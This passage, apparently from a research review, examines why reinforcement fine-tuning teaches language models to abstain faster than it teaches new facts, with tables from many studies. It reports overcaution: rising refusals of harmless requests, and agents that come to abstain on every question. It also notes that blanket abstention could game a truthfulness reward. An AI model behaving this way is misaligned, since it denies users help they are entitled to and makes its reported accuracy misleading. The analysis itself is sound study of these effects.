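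Plain examples also caused more refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious than reasoning examples did. Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 6% to 60% with plain examples, even though four-fifths of the training prompts were harmless, and to 43% with reasoning examples. Gemma's rose from 0.4% to 36% with plain examples but only to 0.8% with reasoning examples. Training a model to decline some requests can therefore easily make it refuse harmless ones too, though this isn't inevitable.

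*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* places single-direction and many-direction models on one spectrum and attributes a model's position to its training recipe rather than its architecture. Nguyen and colleagues found that architecture also matters. They left out methods in which the model generates its own training data, so their results can't show how concentrated abstention becomes under GRPO.

A behaviour controlled by a single direction is easy to change, but it won't change quickly unless the reward favours the change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Refusal and truthfulness, the model's internal marking of statements as true or false, each corresponded to a single direction. Post-training changed the refusal direction but left the truthfulness direction nearly the same, and it hardly moved the places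 where the model stores facts.

### A small distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning may itself favour small changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training, in which the model trains on responses it has just sampled, tends to find the solutions to a new task that are closest to the starting model. Such training can only reweight responses the model already produces, so it tends to preserve their relative proportions.

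Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, abstains 6% of the time and is wrong otherwise, and that the developer rewards correct answers and abstentions equally. If training only removes the wrong answers and keeps the six-to-one ratio, the model ends up abstaining 86% of the time and answering correctly 14% of the time. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the starting one among all those that always earn the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to this closest solution. The proof assumes that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the set of possible models is convex, so any blend of two possible models is also possible. Real networks may not satisfy the second assumption.

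They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO lost less of their earlier ability than those trained on written examples. Divergence from the starting model on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment it accounted for 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. A model's parameters can therefore move a lot while its outputs stay close to the original, or the reverse.

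This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes conservative changes, but it doesn't predict that models will learn to abstain quickly. The theorem applies only to solutions with equal rewards, and the ternary reward is higher for a correct answer than for an abstention. The theorem also describes only the end point of training, not its speed.

Even an explicit KL penalty wouldn't favour abstention at the end of training. With a penalty coefficient β, the best distribution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. At β = 0.04, one extra point of reward raises a response's relative probability by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion. A correct answer that starts at 0.1% would therefore end up far more likely than an abstention that starts at 6%, if training could find it.

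#### What the two changes cost

The distance itself is easy to calculate. If training raises the probability of a response from a to b and leaves the proportions among all other responses unchanged, the divergence from the starting model is

D = b · ln(b / a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b) / (1 − a))

Raising Llama's chance of abstaining on NaturalQuestions from its starting rate of 6% to 90% requires a change of 2.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) per question, while raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 90% requires 5.9. Young's formula for the change needed to make a chosen kind of token more likely gives the same values.

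| Starting probability | Possible example | Cost of reaching 90% | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A fact the model often recalls | 0.8 nats | 3.0 |
| 6% | An abstention | 2.2 nats | 4.9 |
| 0.27% | A birthday guessed at random | 5.0 nats | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | A fact the model hardly ever recalls | 5.9 nats | 9.1 |

Raising the correct answer that starts at 0.1% requires less than three times as much divergence from the starting model as raising the abstention. The change in log-odds, the scale on which a model's scores work, is less than twice as large. When the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, averaged over the starting model's responses, the two are almost equal, at 2.3 nats for the correct answer and 1.9 for the abstention. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this version best predicted forgetting.

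The formula also applies equally to abstentions and answers. A fact the model recalls 30% of the time starts closer to 90% than the abstention does, so if only distance mattered, training should bring such facts to 90% first.

Training also reinforces a rare response less often, which produces a much larger gap in speed. If one adjustable number controls each response's probability and all the alternatives earn the same lower reward, rising to 90% takes about 30 times as long from 0.1% as from 6%. The ternary reward's extra point for a correct answer reduces the ratio to about 15. Distance is therefore a weak explanation by itself, and it also leaves out the spread of abstention between questions.

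### Gains in mathematics from 13 parameters

Large improvements in reasoning can also come from a tiny update. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a correction to them. Fixed random matrices determined the possible corrections, and 13 trainable numbers shared across layers set how the matrices were mixed. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 26 bytes. After training with GRPO, the model scored 91% on GSM8K.

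The size of that gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table, where 76% is the score of the smaller 3B model. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 3. Their results on harder tests make a stronger case:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
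| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training just thirteen parameters gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model. Since a change this small can improve mathematics, needing only a small change doesn't set abstention apart. Small updates also aren't necessarily quick to learn, as the GSM8K runs made three passes through the training problems.

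The result was tested only on mathematics, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. If so, the gain came from better reasoning or better access to what the model already stored.

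Morris and colleagues' count of the information in a reward helps explain why new facts are slower to learn than abstention. If a model samples k responses to a question and each earns 0 or 1, the rewards carry at most k bits, and much less if the result is nearly always the same. Specifying one birthday among 365 dates takes 8.5 bits. When the model guesses at random, a group of eight rewards supplies about 0.22 bits on average, so the model needs about 39 groups to receive as much information as it would get from one written example containing the date.

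To teach a model new facts, an update must also store them. A 26-byte update holds 208 bits, enough for at most 24 random birthdays. Abstaining on every question takes a single bit. Abstaining only on the questions the model would get wrong can take almost as little information, but only if the model already has an internal signal of which questions those are. The size of the change therefore helps explain why abstention is easier to learn than a large set of new facts, but not why it is easier to learn than better reasoning.

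## Why knowledge is gained slowly

Reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model much better at producing facts it already stores, but it is a poor way to teach it new ones. Better recall and new knowledge both raise accuracy, and they are slow to develop for different reasons.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these two kinds of learning using invented countries and capitals. One copy of Pythia-410M, a small language model, first trained on 1,000 facts written as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". A second copy trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements, and could complete nearly all of the new statements. But when the prompt was a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had trained on, the first copy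 got 0% right and the second got 97.7%. The first copy still got 0% after training four times as long on the new capitals.

The skill of retrieving carried over from one set of facts to another. When the early training paired every country with the wrong capital, the model still retrieved 64% of the new capitals from the list prompt. When the early training used currencies instead of capitals, it retrieved 90%. A model can therefore gain access to many facts at once by learning a skill that isn't specific to any of them. This shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing. The experiment used small models and supervised training, so it doesn't show that reinforcement works the same way.

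### Better recall from a binary reward

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall when the model can't reason its way to an answer. Each question needed only one fact. They prompted the model to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible, without documents or written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded the answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for eight passes through the data, with five rollouts per question and a very weak KL penalty.

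They also removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so a model couldn't score by memorizing answers from training. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| NaturalQuestions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
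| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain in accuracy of about 27%, which matches the mean over all twelve cells. Without SimpleQA, the mean is about 36%, or 10 percentage points. Supervised training on the same questions helped much less, and on NaturalQuestions it slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model also barely helped, so most of the correct answers gained through reinforcement fine-tuning had not been the untrained model's most common answers.

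Part of the measured gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 graded answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that the people rejected, but it rejected some that they accepted, 11 from before training and 5 from after. Correct answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the grader's count, but from 56 to 64 by the human count. The samples are too small to correct the main results, but they suggest that the true improvement in recall is somewhat smaller than the table implies.

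SimpleQA is the question set on which training most clearly failed to add knowledge. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, since a model that is right 4% of the time gives the algorithm little to reinforce. Sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other question sets, where correct answers were plentiful, also gained little on SimpleQA. Many of its facts are obscure, and models of this size may not store them.

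### Which wrong answers training repairs

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per test question from each untrained model and counted the correct ones. They then took the questions that the untrained model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and checked how many the trained model got right. These are the results on NaturalQuestions:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Questions repaired |
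|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

The more often the model produced the correct answer before training, the more likely training was to make that answer its first choice. The trained models found as many correct answers in one or two tries as the untrained models found in 16 or 32. By 256 tries the gap had narrowed substantially, so the untrained models could already produce most of these answers given enough tries. Training therefore improved the models' access to knowledge they already had and added little or no new knowledge.

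The repairs in the first row may not be a real exception, because 128 samples can easily miss a fact. An answer with a 1% chance per sample fails to appear in 128 samples 28% of the time. The grader could also have contributed, since people accepted a fifth of the answers it had rejected before training. Some questions may have had no "correct" samples only because the grader rejected the model's phrasing.

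### The value of questions the model never gets right

To find which training questions produced the improvement, Yang and colleagues grouped them by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, then trained separate models on subsets of equal size. Training on questions with at least 65 correct answers achieved 31% of the gain from training on all the questions. Training on those with 3 to 64 achieved 70%, and training on those with none achieved 83%, although questions with none made up about 18% of the full training data.

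This is surprising, because under a binary reward the model learns nothing from a group without a correct rollout. Yang and colleagues attribute it to repeated sampling, which eventually produces some of these answers, and training then reinforces them. The average reward on these questions started extremely low and rose steadily throughout training.

Repeated sampling can't account for all of the steady rise. The model answered each question only 40 times, with five rollouts on each of eight passes. If the correct answer had a 1% chance per rollout, it would turn up at least once for 33% of the questions, and at 0.1%, for only 4%. Training on other questions probably also made correct answers more likely. That must have happened on the test set, where accuracy rose on facts that the model never saw in training. The answers themselves can't have carried over from other questions, but something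 like the general retrieval skill in the experiment by Jang and colleagues may have, or just a better sense of what kind of answer the grader rewarded.

Methods such as KARL reward abstention whenever no rollout in the group is correct. When a question's correct answer appears only once in several hundred samples, nearly every group has no correct rollout. The reward would therefore push the model to abstain on the questions from which Yang and colleagues' models learned the most.

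### Waiting for the first correct answer

Suppose the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of answering a question correctly, and that this chance stays fixed until a correct answer appears. With eight rollouts per visit to the question, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The first correct answer therefore takes about 1 / 0.008, or 125, visits on average, which is 125 passes through the data if the model visits each question once per pass. One question in twenty would take more than 370 visits.

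| Chance per rollout | Example | Average visits to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | An abstention, at Llama's starting rate on NaturalQuestions | 2.6 |
| 1% | A fact the model rarely recalls | 13 |
| 0.27% | A birthday guessed at random | 46 |
| 0.1% | A fact the model hardly ever recalls | 125 |
| 0.01% | The same fact when the model abstains nine times out of ten | 1,250 |

The model also needs many successes. If each one raises the chance of success by a fifth, the first raises it from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the second takes about another 105 visits. At that rate, the chance reaches 10% after about 25 successes and 750 visits.

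By comparison, a single batch of 64 questions with eight rollouts each contains about 31 abstentions at the 6% rate. Quick abstention can also directly slow the gain of knowledge, as the last row of the table shows, because a rollout that abstains can't produce a rare correct answer. If the model learns to abstain on 90% of its attempts at a hard question, the correct answer takes ten times as long to appear.

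The calculation assumes that nothing learned elsewhere helps. That assumption is too pessimistic for stored facts, since Yang and colleagues' models improved within eight passes, but it is about right for an arbitrary birthday that the model never learned.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turn the waiting time into theorems. Their assumptions are strong:

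- Training adjusts only the model's final linear layer, and the features that feed it stay frozen.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, of N tokens, and each token comes from k options.
- Some setting of the final layer scores every correct next token above its rivals by at least a margin γ, as long as the earlier tokens are correct.
- The reward is 1 for the whole correct response and 0 for anything else.

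Suppose the model that supplies the samples gives the correct response with probability at least α. Their training method then brings the expected error on such prompts down to ε in a number of steps that grows as

1 / (α · γ² · ε)

ignoring logarithmic factors and the share of prompts that qualify. The 1/α is the waiting time. An answer that starts at 0.1% takes 100 times as long as one that starts at 10%.

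The margin γ describes how much the prompts have in common. If a model has to learn n unrelated facts with orthogonal features, the largest possible margin is about 1/√n, so 1/γ² is about n and the number of steps grows with the number of facts. A response that suits every prompt, such as "I don't know", needs only one direction in the final layer when the prompts' features are similar, so its margin needn't shrink as the number of questions grows. The theorem therefore implies that models learn to abstain faster both because abstention starts with a higher probability and because the same response works for every prompt.

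The barrier arises on prompts where the base model does no better than picking tokens at random, so that α is 1/k^N. With 1,000 options per token, the correct four-token answer comes up about once in a trillion tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no algorithm with this kind of reward can avoid needing on the order of that many tries. The number of tries needed to get the average error below a given level therefore depends on the hardest prompts the model must solve to reach it. If the base model has at least a 1% chance of answering correctly on all but 5% of prompts, training can reach an error of about 5% in a reasonable number of tries, but going much lower requires solving the remaining prompts.

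They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model gave correct answers more reliably on many problems, but both models failed completely on the hardest ones. Yang and colleagues' results show that a finite number of samples can't distinguish a zero chance of a correct answer from a very small one.

The exponential estimate overstates the difficulty of learning short facts. A pretrained model asked for a birthday already answers with a date, so its chance of being right is about 1 in 365, not one in a trillion. The exponential difficulty matters more for long chains of steps, where the model must get every step right before it receives a reward. Learning short facts is still slow, though less so, because the model has to guess each one correctly before it can be rewarded for it.

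### When training makes correct answers rarer

The waiting time can also grow during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a correct answer's probability can fall a long way before it rises, even while the average reward increases. They call this "coverage collapse". Coverage here means the number of samples the model needs, on average, to produce a best response, not the share of questions it answers.

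The theorem covers a simple case with one prompt, a separate adjustable score for each possible response, and exact gradients, so sampling noise and shared parameters cannot explain the slowdown. Training uses REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, and starts from a model that gives the best response at least one time in six. Even so, for some sets of rewards, the best response becomes exponentially rare before training recovers. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest possible reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, so dividing ε by four doubles the exponent.

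An option to abstain can start the same process. In REINFORCE, each response's score changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the model abstains on 60% of its attempts at a question, answers correctly on 2% and answers wrongly on 38%. The example counts all the wrong answers as one response. With a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the average reward is −0.36.

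| Response | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | +1 | +0.027 | −0.011 |
| Abstention | 60% | 0 | +0.216 | +0.178 |
| Wrong | 38% | −1 | −0.243 | −0.281 |

The correct answer has the highest reward and its score rises, but it becomes less likely because abstention's score rises eight times as fast and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Once the wrong answers have almost disappeared, the correct answer starts to become more likely relative to abstention, but at a rate proportional to its own small probability. This example uses the raw reward, and GRPO's normalization could change the relative rates in small groups.

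A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' theorem. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become very rare.

One remedy is to use a strong penalty and keep replacing the frozen reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Each round makes a small improvement, but the improvements add up. If the algorithm solved every round exactly, a response's probability after t rounds would be proportional to its starting probability times e^(tηr), where r is its reward and η sets the size of each round's change. With η = 1, a correct answer that starts at 1% overtakes an abstention that starts at 6% after two rounds.

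Huang and colleagues prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets avoid the collapse, assuming fixed features and a reward that is a linear function of them. The number of samples these versions need still grows with the number of tries the starting model takes to produce a best response. Resets can keep the model from losing a rare correct answer during training, but they can't supply one it never had.

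### Rewards for partial success

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that limits of this kind come from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME mathematics competition, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before this training, the model gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9% of samples. That rose to 10.2% with a reward only for the final answer, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five intermediate steps, which another language model checked.

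In a simpler test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to produce an exact film quotation, which it initially produced 0.5% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10%, and a reward based on how closely the output matched the quotation, letter by letter, raised it to nearly 50%.

These effects are large, but both behaviours were already present at the start. At 3.9%, more than a quarter of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. Clay and colleagues also trained models to avoid the target before reinforcement began. For the mathematics problem, that model started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although it learned some of the intermediate steps. The experiments are good evidence that a detailed reward speeds up the learning of rare behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can produce behaviour that was absent at the start.

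Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that if the grader can confirm each token as the model writes it, the amount of training needed in the worst case depends on N times k instead of k to the power N, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the number of possible tokens at each position. For a four-token answer with 1,000 possible tokens at each position, this reduces the figure from a trillion to 4,000.

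Partial credit could also help a model learn a birthday. If the grader gives some credit for the right month, a guessing model needs about 12 tries to find the month and then about 30 to find the day, instead of about 365 to guess the whole date. But the grader has then revealed the date in two steps. Many facts also have no clear partly correct answer. It's hard to say, for example, which wrong surname is closest to the right one.

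### Putting the answer into the group

A developer willing to reveal the answer can also add it to the group directly. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, tried this with Qwen3-4B and 776 documents about subjects the model knew almost nothing about. The model first trained on written questions and answers from the documents, then did reinforcement learning on a wider range of questions. With plain GRPO in the second stage, it averaged 1.8% on three types of test question, below the untrained model's 4.3%. When they inserted the correct answer into each group and trained the model directly towards it, the average was 35.1%.

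The plain GRPO groups still provided some signal, because the reward also gave points for formatting and for words that overlapped with the right answer. A well-formatted wrong answer could therefore receive a positive advantage, which may be why the model ended up worse than it began.

On questions that asked for a single fact, the best purely supervised method scored 54.5%, slightly above the 52.5% for Hou and colleagues' method. On questions that required combining facts, their method scored 31.7%, compared with 7.1% for the supervised method. So the model learned the facts from written answers, and reinforcement mainly helped it use them.

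### New facts are slow in supervised training too

Every example in supervised training contains a correct answer, so the model does not have to generate one before learning from it. If having to generate correct answers were the only obstacle to learning new facts, supervised training should teach them as quickly as anything else.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. When half of the training examples were unknown facts, the model learned the known ones much sooner. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes, it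 had learned all the training examples.

Supervised training, like a run that rewards abstention, also teaches a general behaviour first. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model that learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes and reached 93% accuracy on known facts held out of training. The model learned new facts later, and as it did, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. That accuracy stayed level when the training data contained no new facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) summarizes evidence that models need more supervision and more time to acquire weakly stored facts than strongly stored ones.

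Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied why models gain knowledge slowly by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned which values were common, such as typical birthplaces. Their performance then stalled at the level achievable without knowledge of any individual, before they began to link names to facts. The stall lasted longer as the number of people increased, almost in proportion. During the stall, the models were forming the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the position where they must predict the fact.

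A pretrained model already has such patterns, and they stayed stable when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people. But within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data only partly helped. A much simpler network without attention behaved similarly, so this interference probably happens because new facts overwrite old ones in the layers that store them.

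The model would be slow to store new facts anyway, and reinforcement learning adds a wait for a correct sample. But this wait also gives the facts it already knows some protection. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts for 50 passes, accuracy on the facts it had known best fell to 56%, from 96% at the best checkpoint. Supervised training makes the model fit every example, even when it has no basis for the answer, whereas a binary reward gives it no training signal on questions it never gets right.

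## Whether fast abstention tracks what the model knows

A model that begins to abstain within 50 steps may have learned to distinguish the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, or it may just abstain more readily on all of them. Suppose the model has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and abstains when the signal falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it withhold more answers, both wrong and correct, while improving the signal lets it withhold more wrong answers for each correct one. So if a model already has a good signal but always answers, training can make it selective just by raising the threshold, without improving the signal.

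### Comparing with random silence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 40 right and 60 wrong, and two training runs each cut the wrong answers to 20. In the first run, the model learns to abstain on 40 questions it would have got wrong and 2 it would have got right. In the second, it learns to abstain at random on about two-thirds of all questions, so it also loses about two-thirds of its correct answers.

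| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% |
| Selective | 38 | 42 | 20 | 66% |
| Silent at random | 13 | 67 | 20 | 40% |

Both trained models have a hallucination rate of 20%, so comparing how well they abstain requires another measure. Selective accuracy, the share of attempted answers that are correct, works because abstaining at random doesn't change it.

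The table matches the two models on wrong answers. Matching them on coverage is a harder test. A model that answered a random 58 of the questions would get about 23 right, compared with 38 for the selective model.

The next table shows the coverage comparison for the models that Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward. The expected figure is the untrained model's selective accuracy multiplied by the trained model's coverage. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning problems.

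| Test and model | Selective accuracy, before → after | Correct after training | Expected from random silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Llama | 41% → 75% | 34.9% | 19.1% |
| NaturalQuestions, Qwen | 34% → 70% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| BioASQ, Llama | 56% → 91% | 39.0% | 24.1% |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 55% → 78% | 25.2% | 17.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama | 66% → 74% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen | 72% → 73% | 61.5% | 60.5% |

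On NaturalQuestions, both models abstained selectively, keeping about twice as many correct answers as they would have if they had abstained at random. Some of this difference could come from better recall, which training can also improve. But even if the models could answer as well as those trained with the binary reward, which got 56.3% and 37.0% of questions right, abstaining at random would have left only 26% and 6% correct.

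Qwen also lost nearly half of the correct answers it had given before training. Its ability to choose when to abstain mostly didn't carry over to BIG-Bench Hard, whose reasoning problems were very different from the training questions. It abstained more often on them, but its choice of when to do so was hardly better than chance.

These figures come from the end of training, so they don't show how selective the first abstentions were. The faster collapses suggest that a model can become more likely to abstain well before it learns which questions to abstain on. The 1.5B model that Che and colleagues trained stopped answering easy questions within ten steps, and the search agent in *To Answer or to Abstain* ended up abstaining on everything.

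### Measuring the threshold and the signal

Signal detection theory measures the two separately. In the terms that Laubrock (2026) uses in *Represented but misread*, sensitivity is the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the criterion is the tendency to give one response rather than the other. For abstention, let H be the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and F the share of the other questions on which it abstains. Then

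d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is zero for random silence. A higher criterion means that the model is more reluctant to abstain.

In the 100-question example, the selective model abstains on 67% of the questions it would have got wrong and 5% of those it would have got right, which gives a d′ of 2.1. If it kept that d′ and lowered its criterion to zero, it would answer 34 questions correctly and 9 incorrectly.

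*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies these measures to AI agents given tasks, some of which they should decline. d′ barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek models, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. These values imply that abstention on tasks that called for it fell from about 56% to 46%, although the newer models were no worse at telling the two kinds of task apart. Training that rewards action would produce this pattern.

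The same calculation works for the models that Liang and colleagues trained on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Training | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 19% | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Supervised only | 52% | 17% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement only | 65% | 13% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 68% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82% | 36% | 1.3 | −0.3 |

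Removing the penalty for needless abstention changed the criterion but not d′. Reinforcement alone, however, raised d′ from below zero to 1.5, so it can teach a model to discriminate as well as to abstain more. The task was relatively easy in one respect, because the question often shows that something is missing, whereas a question about someone's birthday looks the same whether or not the model has stored the date.

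### Abstentions that replace wrong answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that abstention can track knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on factual requests from real conversations. A second model compared each response with documents retrieved from the web. The reward, called Binary RAR, was 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned the same reward as a correct answer.

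They then tested the model on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Measure | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained after training | 55.2% | 27.5% |
| Wrong, before → after | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Selective accuracy, before → after | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer, before → after | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

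On PopQA, the trained model answered 18% of all questions correctly, compared with the 10% it would have answered correctly if it had abstained equally often but at random. On GPQA, the figures were 44% and 36%. Training hardly changed the model's accuracy when it had to answer, so its knowledge had stayed about the same, and it made fewer errors because it had become better at choosing when to answer.

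Chen and colleagues argue that keeping correct answers and replacing wrong ones is the easiest way to raise this reward while staying close to the original model. That is plausible, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee it, because a model that abstained on every short question would also get the maximum reward. The researchers used a KL penalty and stopped training if the score on any of their general ability tests fell by more than 10%, which may have prevented such a collapse.

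### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention *a*, which they varied between runs. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The columns for each model give correct answers, abstentions, wrong answers and selective accuracy.

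| Reward a | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Selective accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 49% | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 50% | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 71% | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | – | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 | 82% |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. At that reward, abstaining is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is below 25%, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. As the reward rose, both models abstained more and their selective accuracy increased, until Granite stopped answering altogether. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward increased by 0.25.

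In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, this model answered 13% of questions correctly, answered 14% incorrectly and abstained on 73%. Its selective accuracy, the share of attempted answers that were correct, was 48%, the same as that of the untrained model when given the "I don't know" option. The model that skipped the initial fine-tuning abstained about as often but reached 71%. Supervised examples that ignore what a model knows may therefore teach it to abstain at random, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

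These comparisons rest on only about 100 test questions. Granite's 15 correct answers at a reward of 0, for instance, are only about five more than it would have kept by abstaining at random. In the larger tests in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, changing the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases, although Jha and colleagues describe the reward as a direct way to control caution.

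### Abstention that comes from the prompt

A model's readiness to abstain can change without any training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "abstention inflation". The researchers gave three commercial models true-or-false logic questions with definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell from about 79% to 60%. Random words such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. When the researchers removed the third option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right.

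Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But on questions where guessing is right half the time, a model can score 66% by knowing only about 32% of the answers and guessing the rest. The models also abstained selectively. When they had the "Unknown" option, about 91% of the true-or-false answers they still gave were correct, compared with 79% without that option. One model's output described its use of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is at least as consistent with real uncertainty as with imitation.

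Whether these abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At 66% accuracy, with 1 point for a correct answer, answering gains 0.32 points on average if the penalty is 1 point, but loses 0.87 if it is 4.5. The extra option had little effect on multiple-choice questions, and the models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer. So the study is good evidence that offering the option can shift the threshold for abstaining, but weaker evidence that abstention has little to do with uncertainty.

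Moon (2026) found an even larger effect of wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon prompted 12 checkpoints from four families of open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

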